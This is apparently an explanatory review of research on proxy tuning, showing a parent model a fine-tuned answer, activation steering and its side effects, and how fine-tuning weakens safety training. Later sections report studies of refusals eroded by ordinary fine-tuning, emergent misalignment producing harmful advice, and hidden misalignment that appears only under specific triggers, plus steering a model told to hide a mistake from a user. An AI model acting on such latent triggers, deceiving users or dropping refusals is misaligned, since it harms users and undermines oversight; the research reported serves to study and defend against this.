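Suppose someone asks for the capital of Turkey. A large untuned model has learned the answer but tends to continue with another question, as if the text were a quiz. A small tuned model answers the question, but incorrectly.

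| Next token | Large untuned | Small tuned | Small untuned | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankara | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 87% |
| Istanbul | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12% |
| What | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2% |

On its own, the large model writes "What" 71% of the time, and the small tuned model writes "Istanbul" 71% of the time. The combination usually writes "Ankara", because fine-tuning taught the small model to answer questions without raising the probability of "Istanbul" relative to "Ankara".

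Proxy tuning is closely related to the formula for π*. Solving that formula for the reward gives r = β ln(π*/π₀) plus a constant, so any fine-tuned model and its parent together imply a reward. Proxy tuning takes the reward implied by the small pair and applies it to the large model. It does this one token at a time, so, like lowering the temperature, it doesn't look ahead to complete answers.

### How well does proxy tuning work?

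Liu and colleagues tested proxy tuning on Llama 2, which is now old. The table shows their results for the 70-billion-weight version, with 7-billion-weight models as the small pair. The two coding tests used a small model trained on code, and a problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds.

| Test | Large untuned | Proxy-tuned | Large tuned directly | Small tuned alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
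| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 82.5% |
| Grade-school maths | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% | 23.0% |
| Toxic responses (lower is better) | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 55.9% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% | 81.3% |
| Short Python functions | 62.0% | 70.7% | 89.2% | 68.9% |
| Data-science programming | 43.9% | 50.6% | 67.6% | 53.6% |

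On the first five rows, proxy tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned model and the directly tuned one. But the small tuned model alone closed about 76% of that gap, mostly because it already answered politely and followed instructions. On maths, where size matters more, proxy tuning closed just over half of the gap. In coding, it did worse than the small tuned model alone on one of the two tests.

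TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The proxy-tuned model's written answers were truthful 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned model. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning had eroded some of the large model's knowledge. The evidence is mixed, because the directly tuned model did better on the multiple-choice version of the same test.

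Proxy tuning has to run three models for every token. Two 7-billion-weight helpers add about a fifth to the number of weights in use when the main model has 70 billion, and roughly double it when the main model has 13 billion.

### Does the combination harm other abilities?

An earlier method shows how a helper model can damage a frozen model's general performance while the helper is in use. Ormazabal, Artetxe and Agirre (2023), in *CombLM*, combined the probabilities of a frozen 30-billion-weight model with those of a 1.3-billion-weight model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. They trained a small network to set how much each model contributed. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better.

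The most flexible mixture reduced perplexity on reviews from 20.37 to 15.43, but raised it on general text from 6.82 to 10.07. A simpler mixture, based only on how uncertain each model was, did almost as well on reviews (15.50) and raised perplexity on general text much less (to 7.35). Training the small network on both reviews and general text gave perplexities of 15.45 and 6.85 respectively. This almost eliminated the damage to general text because the network had learned when not to use the helper.

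The original proxy tuning method requires all the models to share a vocabulary of tokens, which limits the choice of helper. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, a unit smaller than most tokens. It used a pair of 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 models to guide an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, and the combination consistently beat both the Llama model and the small tuned model. Pan and colleagues describe δ-Unlearning, which uses small models to learn how to shift a large model's logits so that it stops producing unwanted information. The token-borrowing experiment with Qwen3 combined models more selectively, changing only about 4% of tokens.

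### Showing the original model a fine-tuned answer

Models can also be combined through ordinary text. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) first have a fine-tuned model answer a question. They remove any reasoning before its final answer, then put the question and the answer in the parent model's prompt. They instruct the parent to keep the answer unless it contains a definite error or breaks one of the question's requirements. The parent then writes the final response. This needs no access to either model's weights or probabilities.

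The researchers tested 19 pairs of models on 11 benchmarks. They used eight publicly available models fine-tuned for maths and eight for coding, and trained three themselves to estimate the nutritional content of meals. The parents were instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The table gives averages for each group of models. The last column shows the share of the gap between the worse and better models that the method closed.

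| Models | Test | Parent | Fine-tuned | SFT-as-context | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | AIME 2024 | 11.3% | 56.0% | 53.8% | 95.0% |
| Maths | IFEval (following instructions) | 71.3% | 52.7% | 69.8% | 91.6% |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench | 20.1% | 55.5% | 53.4% | 94.1% |
| Coding | IFEval | 75.0% | 45.1% | 74.8% | 99.4% |
| Coding | CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 95.9% | 62.2% | 93.1% | 91.7% |
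| Nutrition | Average error for meals in English (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 89.2% |
| Nutrition | Recognising that an input isn't food | 98.8% | 22.6% | 98.0% | 98.9% |

Fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 points. SFT-as-context recovered 94.2% of that loss and kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning. In the non-food test, a fine-tuned nutrition model replied to "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. With SFT-as-context, the parent model could reject this answer because it didn't fit the question.

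The average loss depends heavily on two nutrition tests, where scores fell by more than 75 points. Without them, it is about 24 points. Several of the maths models, including s1.1 and LIMO, had forgotten little in Harmon and colleagues' mostly multiple-choice tests. The larger losses here came from tests of how models respond, such as whether they follow instructions or use the right language. These abilities may be easier to recover than lost knowledge, because the parent writes the final response.

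### Questions that need both models

Sending specialised questions to the fine-tuned model and everything else to the parent would be simpler, but some questions need both models. In one example, a user asked for the remainder from a polynomial division, with the answer entirely in lower case. The parent used lower case but made an arithmetic error. The fine-tuned model found the right remainder but labelled it with a capital R. With SFT-as-context, the parent kept the correct working and changed the capital letters to lower case.

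On 420 such maths questions, the parent models met both requirements 21.1% of the time and the fine-tuned models 15.1%. Always picking the better of the two answers, which would require knowing the correct answer in advance, gave 27.2%, while SFT-as-context gave 30.7%. On coding problems that also asked for exactly three lines of comments, SFT-as-context scored 20.7%, compared with 18.7% for always picking the better answer.

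Giving the model a second attempt doesn't explain these results. The parent models in the nutrition task didn't improve their estimates for meals described in English when they read their own first answers instead. The fine-tuned models recognised only 17.9% of non-food inputs after reading their own answers.

Combining probabilities token by token also failed on the nutrition task. In a smaller test, Tang and colleagues averaged the probabilities of each parent and its fine-tuned version. The averaged models recognised 11% to 44% of non-food inputs, compared with 96% to 100% for SFT-as-context. Fine-tuning had made the models so likely to write the English word "contributes" after the name of a food that averaging couldn't prevent it. In concurrent work, Ki and colleagues (2026) found that averaging often prevented forgetting on other tests, so this failure may depend on the task.

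A fine-tuned model can also guide a frozen model other than the one it was trained from. On meal descriptions in English, Gemini 3.5 Flash, a commercial model, had an average error of 17.44, and a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights had an error of 16.46. When Gemini read the Qwen model's estimates first, its error fell to 14.08. This is lower than either model's error alone, so Gemini was not just copying, but combining two separate estimates often reduces error even when neither model has special expertise.

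Tang and colleagues explain their results with the Bayesian account of in-context learning, in which the fine-tuned model's answer helps the parent recognise the task. Their proof assumes that the parent can already give ideal answers once it recognises the task. That is hard to accept for parents that solved only 11.3% of AIME problems by themselves. When they were given answers to those problems, they probably did well mainly by keeping them, as instructed.

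### Where SFT-as-context falls short

Small parents were worse at combining the two sets of requirements. On the maths questions with added instructions, the 7-billion-weight parent often returned only the final answer in a box, without including a certain word or highlighting parts of the text as requested. With this parent, SFT-as-context followed instructions 7.5 points less often than the parent did alone, compared with 1.8 points less often for the 32-billion-weight parent. Leaving out a second copy of the question at the end of the prompt also lowered the average score for following instructions, from 45.8% to 36.1%.

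The parent can also rely too heavily on the answer it receives. Tang and colleagues tried the method with seven models that had been altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. The original models complied with 17.4% of such requests and the altered ones with 71.1%. When given the altered models' answers, the original models complied with 62.3%.

The amount of extra computation depends on which model a developer already uses. If they use a fine-tuned maths or coding model, adding the parent increases the number of generated tokens by at most 13%, because the parent's response is much shorter than the fine-tuned model's reasoning. If they use only the parent, adding a fine-tuned model can increase the number far more. On one reading test, the fine-tuned coding models generated an average of 10,799 tokens per question before the parent gave an eight-token answer.

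## Does steering a model's activations leave its other abilities intact?

Steering a model's activations usually weakens some of its other abilities, and the damage grows with the strength of the steering. Mild or selective steering can keep the losses small. In the widest comparison so far, no steering method had a stronger effect than a written prompt without also causing more side effects. The best learned method left the model's answers about as relevant and fluent as fine-tuning did.

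These losses last only while the steering is on. Most of the evidence comes from models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, though one study used a model with 70 billion.

### How a steering vector works

Developers can build steering vectors for other behaviours in much the same way as the vectors for French and formality, by subtracting one average activation from another at a chosen layer:

v = mean activation with the behaviour − mean activation without it

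Software then adds a multiple of the vector to the activation h at that layer, typically at every token:

h becomes h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α weakens the behaviour. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they contained only two and averaged (3, 1) over formal replies and (1, 0) over casual ones. The vector would be the difference, (2, 1), and adding it with α = 0.5 would change an activation of (1, 4) to (2, 4.5).

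The effect of steering depends on which layer is steered. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Steering had the greatest effect at layers 35% to 52% of the way through three of the models, but 63% to 70% of the way through the fourth, a Qwen2.5 model.

Some methods that train the steering vector also have a gate that controls whether or how strongly to steer at each token. For example, A-PSR (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) is trained to imitate the effect of a written prompt, acts at every layer and adjusts its strength to the current activation. Other methods train a separate network that produces the intervention from a written description of the behaviour.

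### Why stronger steering does more damage

Later layers use the same activations for everything the model does. Suppose a later layer recognises arithmetic questions by multiplying the activation by a list of weights r. After steering, it computes:

r · (h + αv) = r · h + α(r · v)

If r · v is zero, steering doesn't affect this calculation. Otherwise, steering disturbs it in proportion to α. A model has so many abilities that a steering vector is likely to affect at least one of them.

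Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that weak steering towards an unrelated topic sometimes raised scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When they reversed the steering vectors, the gains disappeared or became losses.

Xu and colleagues argued that stronger steering can push activations outside the range that later layers learned to handle. The strength at which this happens depends on the size of the activations. A vector of length 2 changes an activation of length 100 only slightly, but it changes one of length 4 a lot. Raj therefore measured strength relative to the typical activation at each layer. Models became worse at predicting ordinary text as this relative strength increased, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

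### How does steering compare with prompting and fine-tuning?

Yang and colleagues developed a set of 15 measures called SteerScope and used it to compare 23 methods, including prompting, LoRA and SFT. They tested versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights. They tried to make the model bring a chosen topic into its answers. If the topic were cooking, the model should mention it even when someone asks about tax.

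The experiment used 500 topics (20 for supervised fine-tuning), each with 72 pairs of example answers, one that mentioned the topic and one that didn't. Another language model scored each new answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the topic. Eleven other measures tracked side effects on abilities such as general knowledge, maths and following instructions, and on social bias and refusals.

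Side effects generally grew with the strength of steering. On the smaller model, A-PSR raised the topic score by 1.20 points but worsened the eleven side-effect measures by an average of 11% of their range. On the larger model, it raised the score by 1.30 points and worsened the measures by an average of 12%. No steering method beat the written prompt on both strength of effect and average side effects.

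That average counts all eleven measures equally, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random weightings. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method, including LoRA and SFT, beat the prompt on both effect and side effects. This share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one when a few measures dominated the average.

The next table shows how some of the methods affected answers to questions in English. Relevance and fluency are also scored from 0 to 2, and all figures are changes from the original model.

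| Method | 2 billion weights: topic gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | 9 billion weights: topic gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the topic | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| One-line standard prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| Averaged steering vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| A-PSR (learned steering) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
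| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| SFT | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

Whether steering beats fine-tuning depends on the steering method. On the larger model, A-PSR had a much stronger effect than LoRA and reduced relevance and fluency about as much. On the smaller model, its effect was again stronger, but it reduced relevance more than LoRA did. The averaged vector had a much weaker effect than LoRA on both models and reduced fluency more. SFT reduced relevance the most of any method in the table, although its figures cover only 13 topics on the smaller model and 15 on the larger one, versus 50 for the other methods.

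Fine-tuning also suffered when examples were scarce. To measure this, Yang and colleagues combined the three scores:

combined score = 3 / (1/topic + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer that scores 2 for topic, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency gets a combined score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the combined score zero. With only 24 example answers per topic, A-PSR raised the larger model's combined score by 0.91, SFT by 0.32, the averaged vector by 0.21 and LoRA by 0.09. The written prompt, which needs no examples, raised it by 1.06.

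The task probably favours prompting over steering. A model can treat an instruction to mention cooking as irrelevant to the right answer on a multiple-choice question, whereas a steering vector acts on every question in the same way. Any answer that has to bring in an unrelated topic will also lose some relevance.

The set-up may have weakened some of the other methods too. Yang and colleagues used very small LoRA adapters in four layers and didn't vary LoRA's strength. They always applied single-layer steering methods at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and later than any of the best layers in Raj's experiments.

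### Does the effect carry over to other languages?

Yang and colleagues tested the methods out of distribution by asking the questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Most methods still introduced the topic about as well as in English, but their side effects were larger. Of the 13 methods that worked reasonably well on the smaller model, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more. On the larger model, 14 of 15 reduced relevance more.

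Prompting and LoRA also reduced relevance. On the larger model, LoRA's loss of relevance rose from 0.19 in English to 0.51 in the other languages, compared with 0.20 to 0.27 for A-PSR and 0.04 to 0.08 for the written prompt. Learned steering therefore carried over to other languages better than LoRA on this model. On the smaller model, A-PSR and LoRA both lost more relevance in the other languages than in English, and A-PSR still lost more than LoRA.

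The table below shows how much of each method's gain in the combined score remained in the other languages.

| Method | 2 billion weights | 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the topic | 100% | 95% |
| A-PSR | 92% | 96% |
| LoRA | 92% | 94% |
| SFT | 68% | 83% |
| Averaged steering vector | 46% | 88% |

### How much steering can a model tolerate?

A developer might accept some damage but want to limit it. Raj looked for the strongest effect he could get from averaged vectors while keeping the loss of ability within a fixed limit. He steered four models towards and away from seven behaviours, such as refusing requests and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), for a total of 56 cases.

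For each case, he chose the layer where steering had the most effect, then the most effective strength that kept losses on three tests of knowledge and common sense within a limit. He then tried these settings, unchanged, on new questions. A setting passed if it still had the intended effect and kept losses within the limit on all three tests.

| Largest loss allowed | Cases with a usable setting | Kept the effect and stayed within the limit on new questions |
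|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

With the 1-point limit, steering still changed the behaviour as intended in 23 of the 24 settings, so nearly all the failures came from lost abilities. Steering raised the probability of the intended answer to two-choice questions by an average of 12.4 percentage points across all settings. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

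The results for the 1-point limit probably make steering look more harmful than it was. Raj required the whole margin of error to stay within the limit, and the tests were too small for such a strict rule. Suppose steering changes 5% of the answers to 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. The margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.05 / 1,500) = 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points

This steering would usually fail even though it does no harm on average. Raj acknowledges that this strictness may partly explain the low survival rate. The 3-point limit is a fairer test.

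Settings chosen to stay within the 3-point limit on three tests still harmed other abilities. Accuracy on 64 grade-school maths problems fell by an average of 10.2 points. The fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases, because 64 problems are too few to measure each case precisely. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising by an average of 6.6%.

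### Does steering work outside the examples used to build it?

Raj also built sycophancy vectors from questions about politics and tested them on questions about language research, and vice versa. The vectors moved the answers in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, but the effect was statistically clear in only 9. When a vector clearly worked on its own subject, its effect on the other was typically a little under half as large.

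Writing an open-ended response was a harder test than choosing between two answers. Another language model scored these responses from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Making things up | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only behaviour that steering could both increase and reduce as intended. Steering the models away from making things up made them do it more. With some prompts, Llama 3.1 also kept writing until it reached the length limit, a failure that a two-choice test can't detect. A vector that works on multiple-choice questions may therefore need retesting before anyone uses it in a chatbot.

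### Which other behaviours change?

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others. They defined 67 behaviours, including conciseness, showing initiative and admitting uncertainty, and tested three Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 12 billion weights. They could reliably steer about 50 of the behaviours in each model, and scored every response on all 67.

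Between a third and a half of the possible side effects were statistically clear, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4. This was measured across the full range of steering strengths that still produced normal text, so mild steering would change scores less. Random vectors changed scores by about 0.007.

Many of these changes are not harmful, and they are less varied than they appear. About 64% of the variation came from a single pattern, in which steering tended to make answers either longer and more explanatory or shorter and plainer, so many behaviours changed together.

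Developers sometimes check for side effects by comparing the directions of two steering vectors, assuming that similar vectors have similar effects. Ong and colleagues found that similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

One reason is that similarity is the same in both directions, so no measure of it can predict both side effects when two behaviours affect each other in opposite ways. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that clearly affected each other, 18% to 26% had opposite effects like this.

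### Can developers forecast the side effects?

Ong and colleagues forecast side effects by estimating what happens to a vector as it passes through the model. From ordinary, unsteered responses, they learned a matrix W that predicts a later layer's activations from those at the steered layer. They also learned a probe r for each behaviour, a list of numbers that detects the behaviour in the later activations. If v is the steering vector, the forecast is:

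predicted side effect = r · (Wv)

Steering towards one behaviour can change another even when their vectors are at right angles. Suppose the vector for thoroughness is (1, 0), the vector for admitting uncertainty is (0, 1), and each behaviour's probe is the same as its vector. If the layers between the steering and the probes turn (1, 0) into (1, 0.5), steering towards thoroughness raises the uncertainty score by 0.5. If they turn (0, 1) into (−0.3, 1), steering towards admitting uncertainty lowers the thoroughness score by 0.3. A similarity check would predict neither side effect, because the original vectors have a similarity of zero.

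For the 10% of side effects they predicted would be largest, the researchers correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common direction would have been correct in 50% to 58% of cases. The method needed at most about 2,000 ordinary responses, whereas measuring all the side effects in one model took about 128,000 steered responses.

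The forecasts were less accurate about the size of side effects. Predicted and measured rankings of the side effects correlated at only 0.27 to 0.39, whereas repeated measurements correlated with each other at 0.79 to 0.91. The forecasts can help a developer decide what to test, but the developer still needs to run the tests.

### Steering only where it is needed

Ordinary steering changes the activations at every token, including tokens that already show the desired behaviour. A gate can make steering skip those tokens. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested this on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. They gave the model malicious instructions, such as to hide a mistake from a user, and steered it back towards honesty. In a separate experiment, they told it to be dismissive and steered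 it towards compassion.

They measured how far each activation lay along the honesty vector and trained a simple classifier to find the dividing line between honest and dishonest responses. Both gated methods change only the activations of tokens that fall below this line. One moves each of those activations to a fixed target on the honest side. The other reflects each one across the line, so an activation just below it moves only slightly.

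Suppose the line is at 0 and the target is at 10. A token at −1 moves 11 units with the target method but only 2 with a simple reflection. A token at −6 moves 16 units with the target method and 12 with the reflection.

The next table compares both methods with ordinary steering. Honesty and compassion scores run from 0 to 100 and come from tests with the malicious instructions.

| Method | Honesty | MMLU during honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU during compassion steering |
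|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Ordinary steering | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Gated, fixed target | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Gated, reflection | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

Steering towards honesty with the fixed-target method lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points, more than ordinary steering did. Tokens from exam questions often fell near or below the dividing line, so the gate classified them as dishonest and the method moved their activations all the way to the target. Reflection changed them much less and lowered the score by only about 3 points, but it also restored less honesty. The fixed-target method didn't have this problem on a 27-billion-weight Qwen3.6 model. A gate protects other abilities only if it can detect when the model needs no correction, and how well it does so can vary between models.

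Gating also helped in long conversations. When the Llama model was steered towards compassion for ten turns, ordinary steering increased repeated four-word sequences from about 4% of a response to 18%, while Reflection caused no such increase.

The honesty vector came from only 50 scenarios but worked well beyond them. On MASK, a separate test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the share of honest answers rose from 53.6% to 75.5% with reflection and 81.2% with the fixed target. The researchers also steered the impostors in *Among Us*, whose role is to deceive the other players. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 80% with reflection and 95% with the fixed target. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to greater honesty. The reflection result is better evidence for that, because the fixed-target method had also damaged the model's knowledge and its impostors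 may have played worse for that reason.

Steering can also be made selective by changing only a few of the numbers in an activation. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* with a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, which answered 70.5% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly without steering. Steering all 128 numbers from one attention head raised accuracy to 73.7%, while steering a single well-chosen number raised it to 74.5%. The researchers had tried 32 of the numbers, so luck may explain part of the small difference.

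The full version of their method had almost no effect in SteerScope. It multiplies existing activations instead of adding a vector. This may work for choosing between "yes" and "no" but not for introducing a topic the question doesn't mention.

### Steering only at the start

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, showed that brief steering at the start can influence a whole response, as a prompt does. They steered the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next few, and then let the model continue normally. In one example, steering a single token made the model begin its reply to a dangerous request with "Sorry", and it completed the refusal without further steering.

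Part of the explanation is how the model's attention heads work. Each head computes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. Suppose the last token of a question has weight a and information x, and an added instruction would have weight b and information y. Together they would contribute ax + by to the weighted sum and a + b to the total weight. If steering gives the last token a weight of a + b and changes its information to (ax + by)/(a + b), the head produces the same output as it would with the instruction.

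Zhu and Zhu proved that a vector can achieve this under certain conditions. The proof applies to one layer at a time and assumes the rest of the context stays fixed, so it doesn't show that steering and prompting are equivalent in a whole model.

They tested the method on four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. The tasks were to refuse harmful requests, control sentiment and politeness, and put the answers to maths problems in a particular format. Steering one or five tokens often kept most of the effect of steering the whole response and did less damage to knowledge or maths. Steering five tokens generally gave more control than steering one, but reduced the models' other abilities somewhat more. The effect could also last through a long solution and change the format of the final answer.

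Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting a maths answer in a box. Steering gave more control over refusals and over writing the answer without a box. The models may have tended to box their answers by default, so that an instruction to leave out the box had to overcome this tendency. Steering may therefore be most useful when a model can interpret an instruction but tends not to follow it.

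### Steering during fine-tuning

Developers can also use steering to limit the side effects of fine-tuning. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built vectors for unwanted traits, including sycophancy and making things up, in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Fine-tuning on flawed data strengthened these traits. Subtracting the vectors while the fine-tuned model ran weakened the traits but could also lower MMLU accuracy.

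They got a better balance by adding the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. The vector already produces the trait shown in the flawed training examples, so the weights need to change less to fit them. The resulting models showed less of the trait and kept more of their general knowledge than models steered at inference. This approach makes fine-tuning safer but doesn't replace it, because it still changes the weights.

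## Is safety training better preserved when the weights are left alone?

Safety training usually survives better when the weights are left alone. Fine-tuning on harmless material can make a model much more likely to answer dangerous requests, and the change affects every later conversation. Even with unchanged weights, a few examples of bad advice in a prompt can lead some models to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, although many do not. Safety measures that don't change the weights can work well, but anyone who controls how the model runs can switch them off.

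### How much does ordinary fine-tuning weaken refusals?

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning a chat model can undo part of its training to refuse harmful requests, even when nobody intends it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then tested them with 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the answers, and the share with the worst possible score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.

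*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found larger losses with only 100 Alpaca examples. The table shows how often two newer models, with 8 and 7 billion weights, gave unsafe answers to harmful requests.

| Model and training | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
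| Qwen2.5, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Guo and colleagues used a higher learning rate and smaller batches than Qi and colleagues used in their main Llama experiment, and both choices tend to increase the damage to safety training. Training all of Llama's weights on 5,000 examples also cut its MMLU score from 68.6% to 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so few developers would release that model. The LoRA model is more worrying in practice because it still scored 65.3% on MMLU while giving unsafe answers to 44.8% of harmful requests. Developers who tested only its knowledge would have seen little sign of the problem.

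Fine-tuning's effect on safety varies with the model and the subject. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on grade-school maths substantially weakened the safety of two models, one with 2 billion weights and one with 8 billion. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical fine-tuning made one family of models consistently safer and three others less safe.

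### Can developers prevent or repair the loss?

Mixing safety examples into the new training data helps only partly. When Qi and colleagues added 250 to 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 19.7% at best, still well above the original model's 5.5%. The method in *RefusalGuard* restricts how training can change the model's internal handling of refusals, and it preserved safety much better than ordinary LoRA. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety as a case of forgetting and adapts existing remedies for forgetting.

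Surprisingly few examples can restore safety after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues eliminated unsafe answers by training on 10 safety examples after the 100 ordinary ones, or on 50 after the 5,000. They also found that a fine-tuned model's preference for refusal words still rose through its later layers, but its preference for compliant words rose more. The model had apparently kept much of what it needed to refuse, which fits the view that fine-tuning often makes an ability harder to access before it erases it.

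A model that refused every request would score perfectly on harmful ones, so *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming. The software includes methods for repairing weights, training more safely, unlearning harmful behaviour and steering. Its comparisons of repaired weights exclude steering because steering doesn't produce a new model, so they can't show whether steering protects safety better than repairing the weights does.

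### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also create harmful behaviour that wasn't in the training data, an effect Betley and colleagues (2025) called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, including dangerous medical advice and praise for Nazis.

The rate depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that it was 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions registered in advance. Models trained on secure code didn't show the effect. In the original tests, neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, which suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered.

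Fine-tuning on data other than code can cause the same problem. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. All these datasets caused broad misalignment, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. RL that rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect.

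Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o but saw it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, which had 235 and 671 billion weights. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. The comparison was stricter than many because it counted only the harm that insecure code caused beyond the effect of training on secure code. But small models can become misaligned after training on other kinds of data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice, whereas more than 95% of the original model's answers were aligned.

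Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the spread of misalignment is partly predictable. Before any harmful training, they measured how close each test prompt's activations were to the average activations for the training prompts. After training, the closest test prompts tended to produce the most harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. They also found that training examples written as advice caused significantly more misalignment than examples with the same content written as code.

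These rates are hard to compare between studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that they depend on the judge, the scoring threshold and the prompts, and that a judge can mistake a loss of ability for a change in behaviour. Two models with the same overall rate can also misbehave in different ways.

### Does more training remove the misalignment?

Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for caution about this result. In its experiments, misalignment at first seemed to vanish after a few good examples, but largely because the training answers differed in length. Once the researchers corrected for length, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

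The misalignment may also be hidden. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When the fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

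The same pattern appeared when insecure code was mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. With up to 90% insecure code in its training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. When the prompt asked for answers in a code format, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. Models trained only on insecure code still gave some misaligned answers to such prompts after further training on 10,000 harmless examples. Even models trained on insecure code for teaching, which had seemed safe in the original study, misbehaved when prompts resembled their training data.

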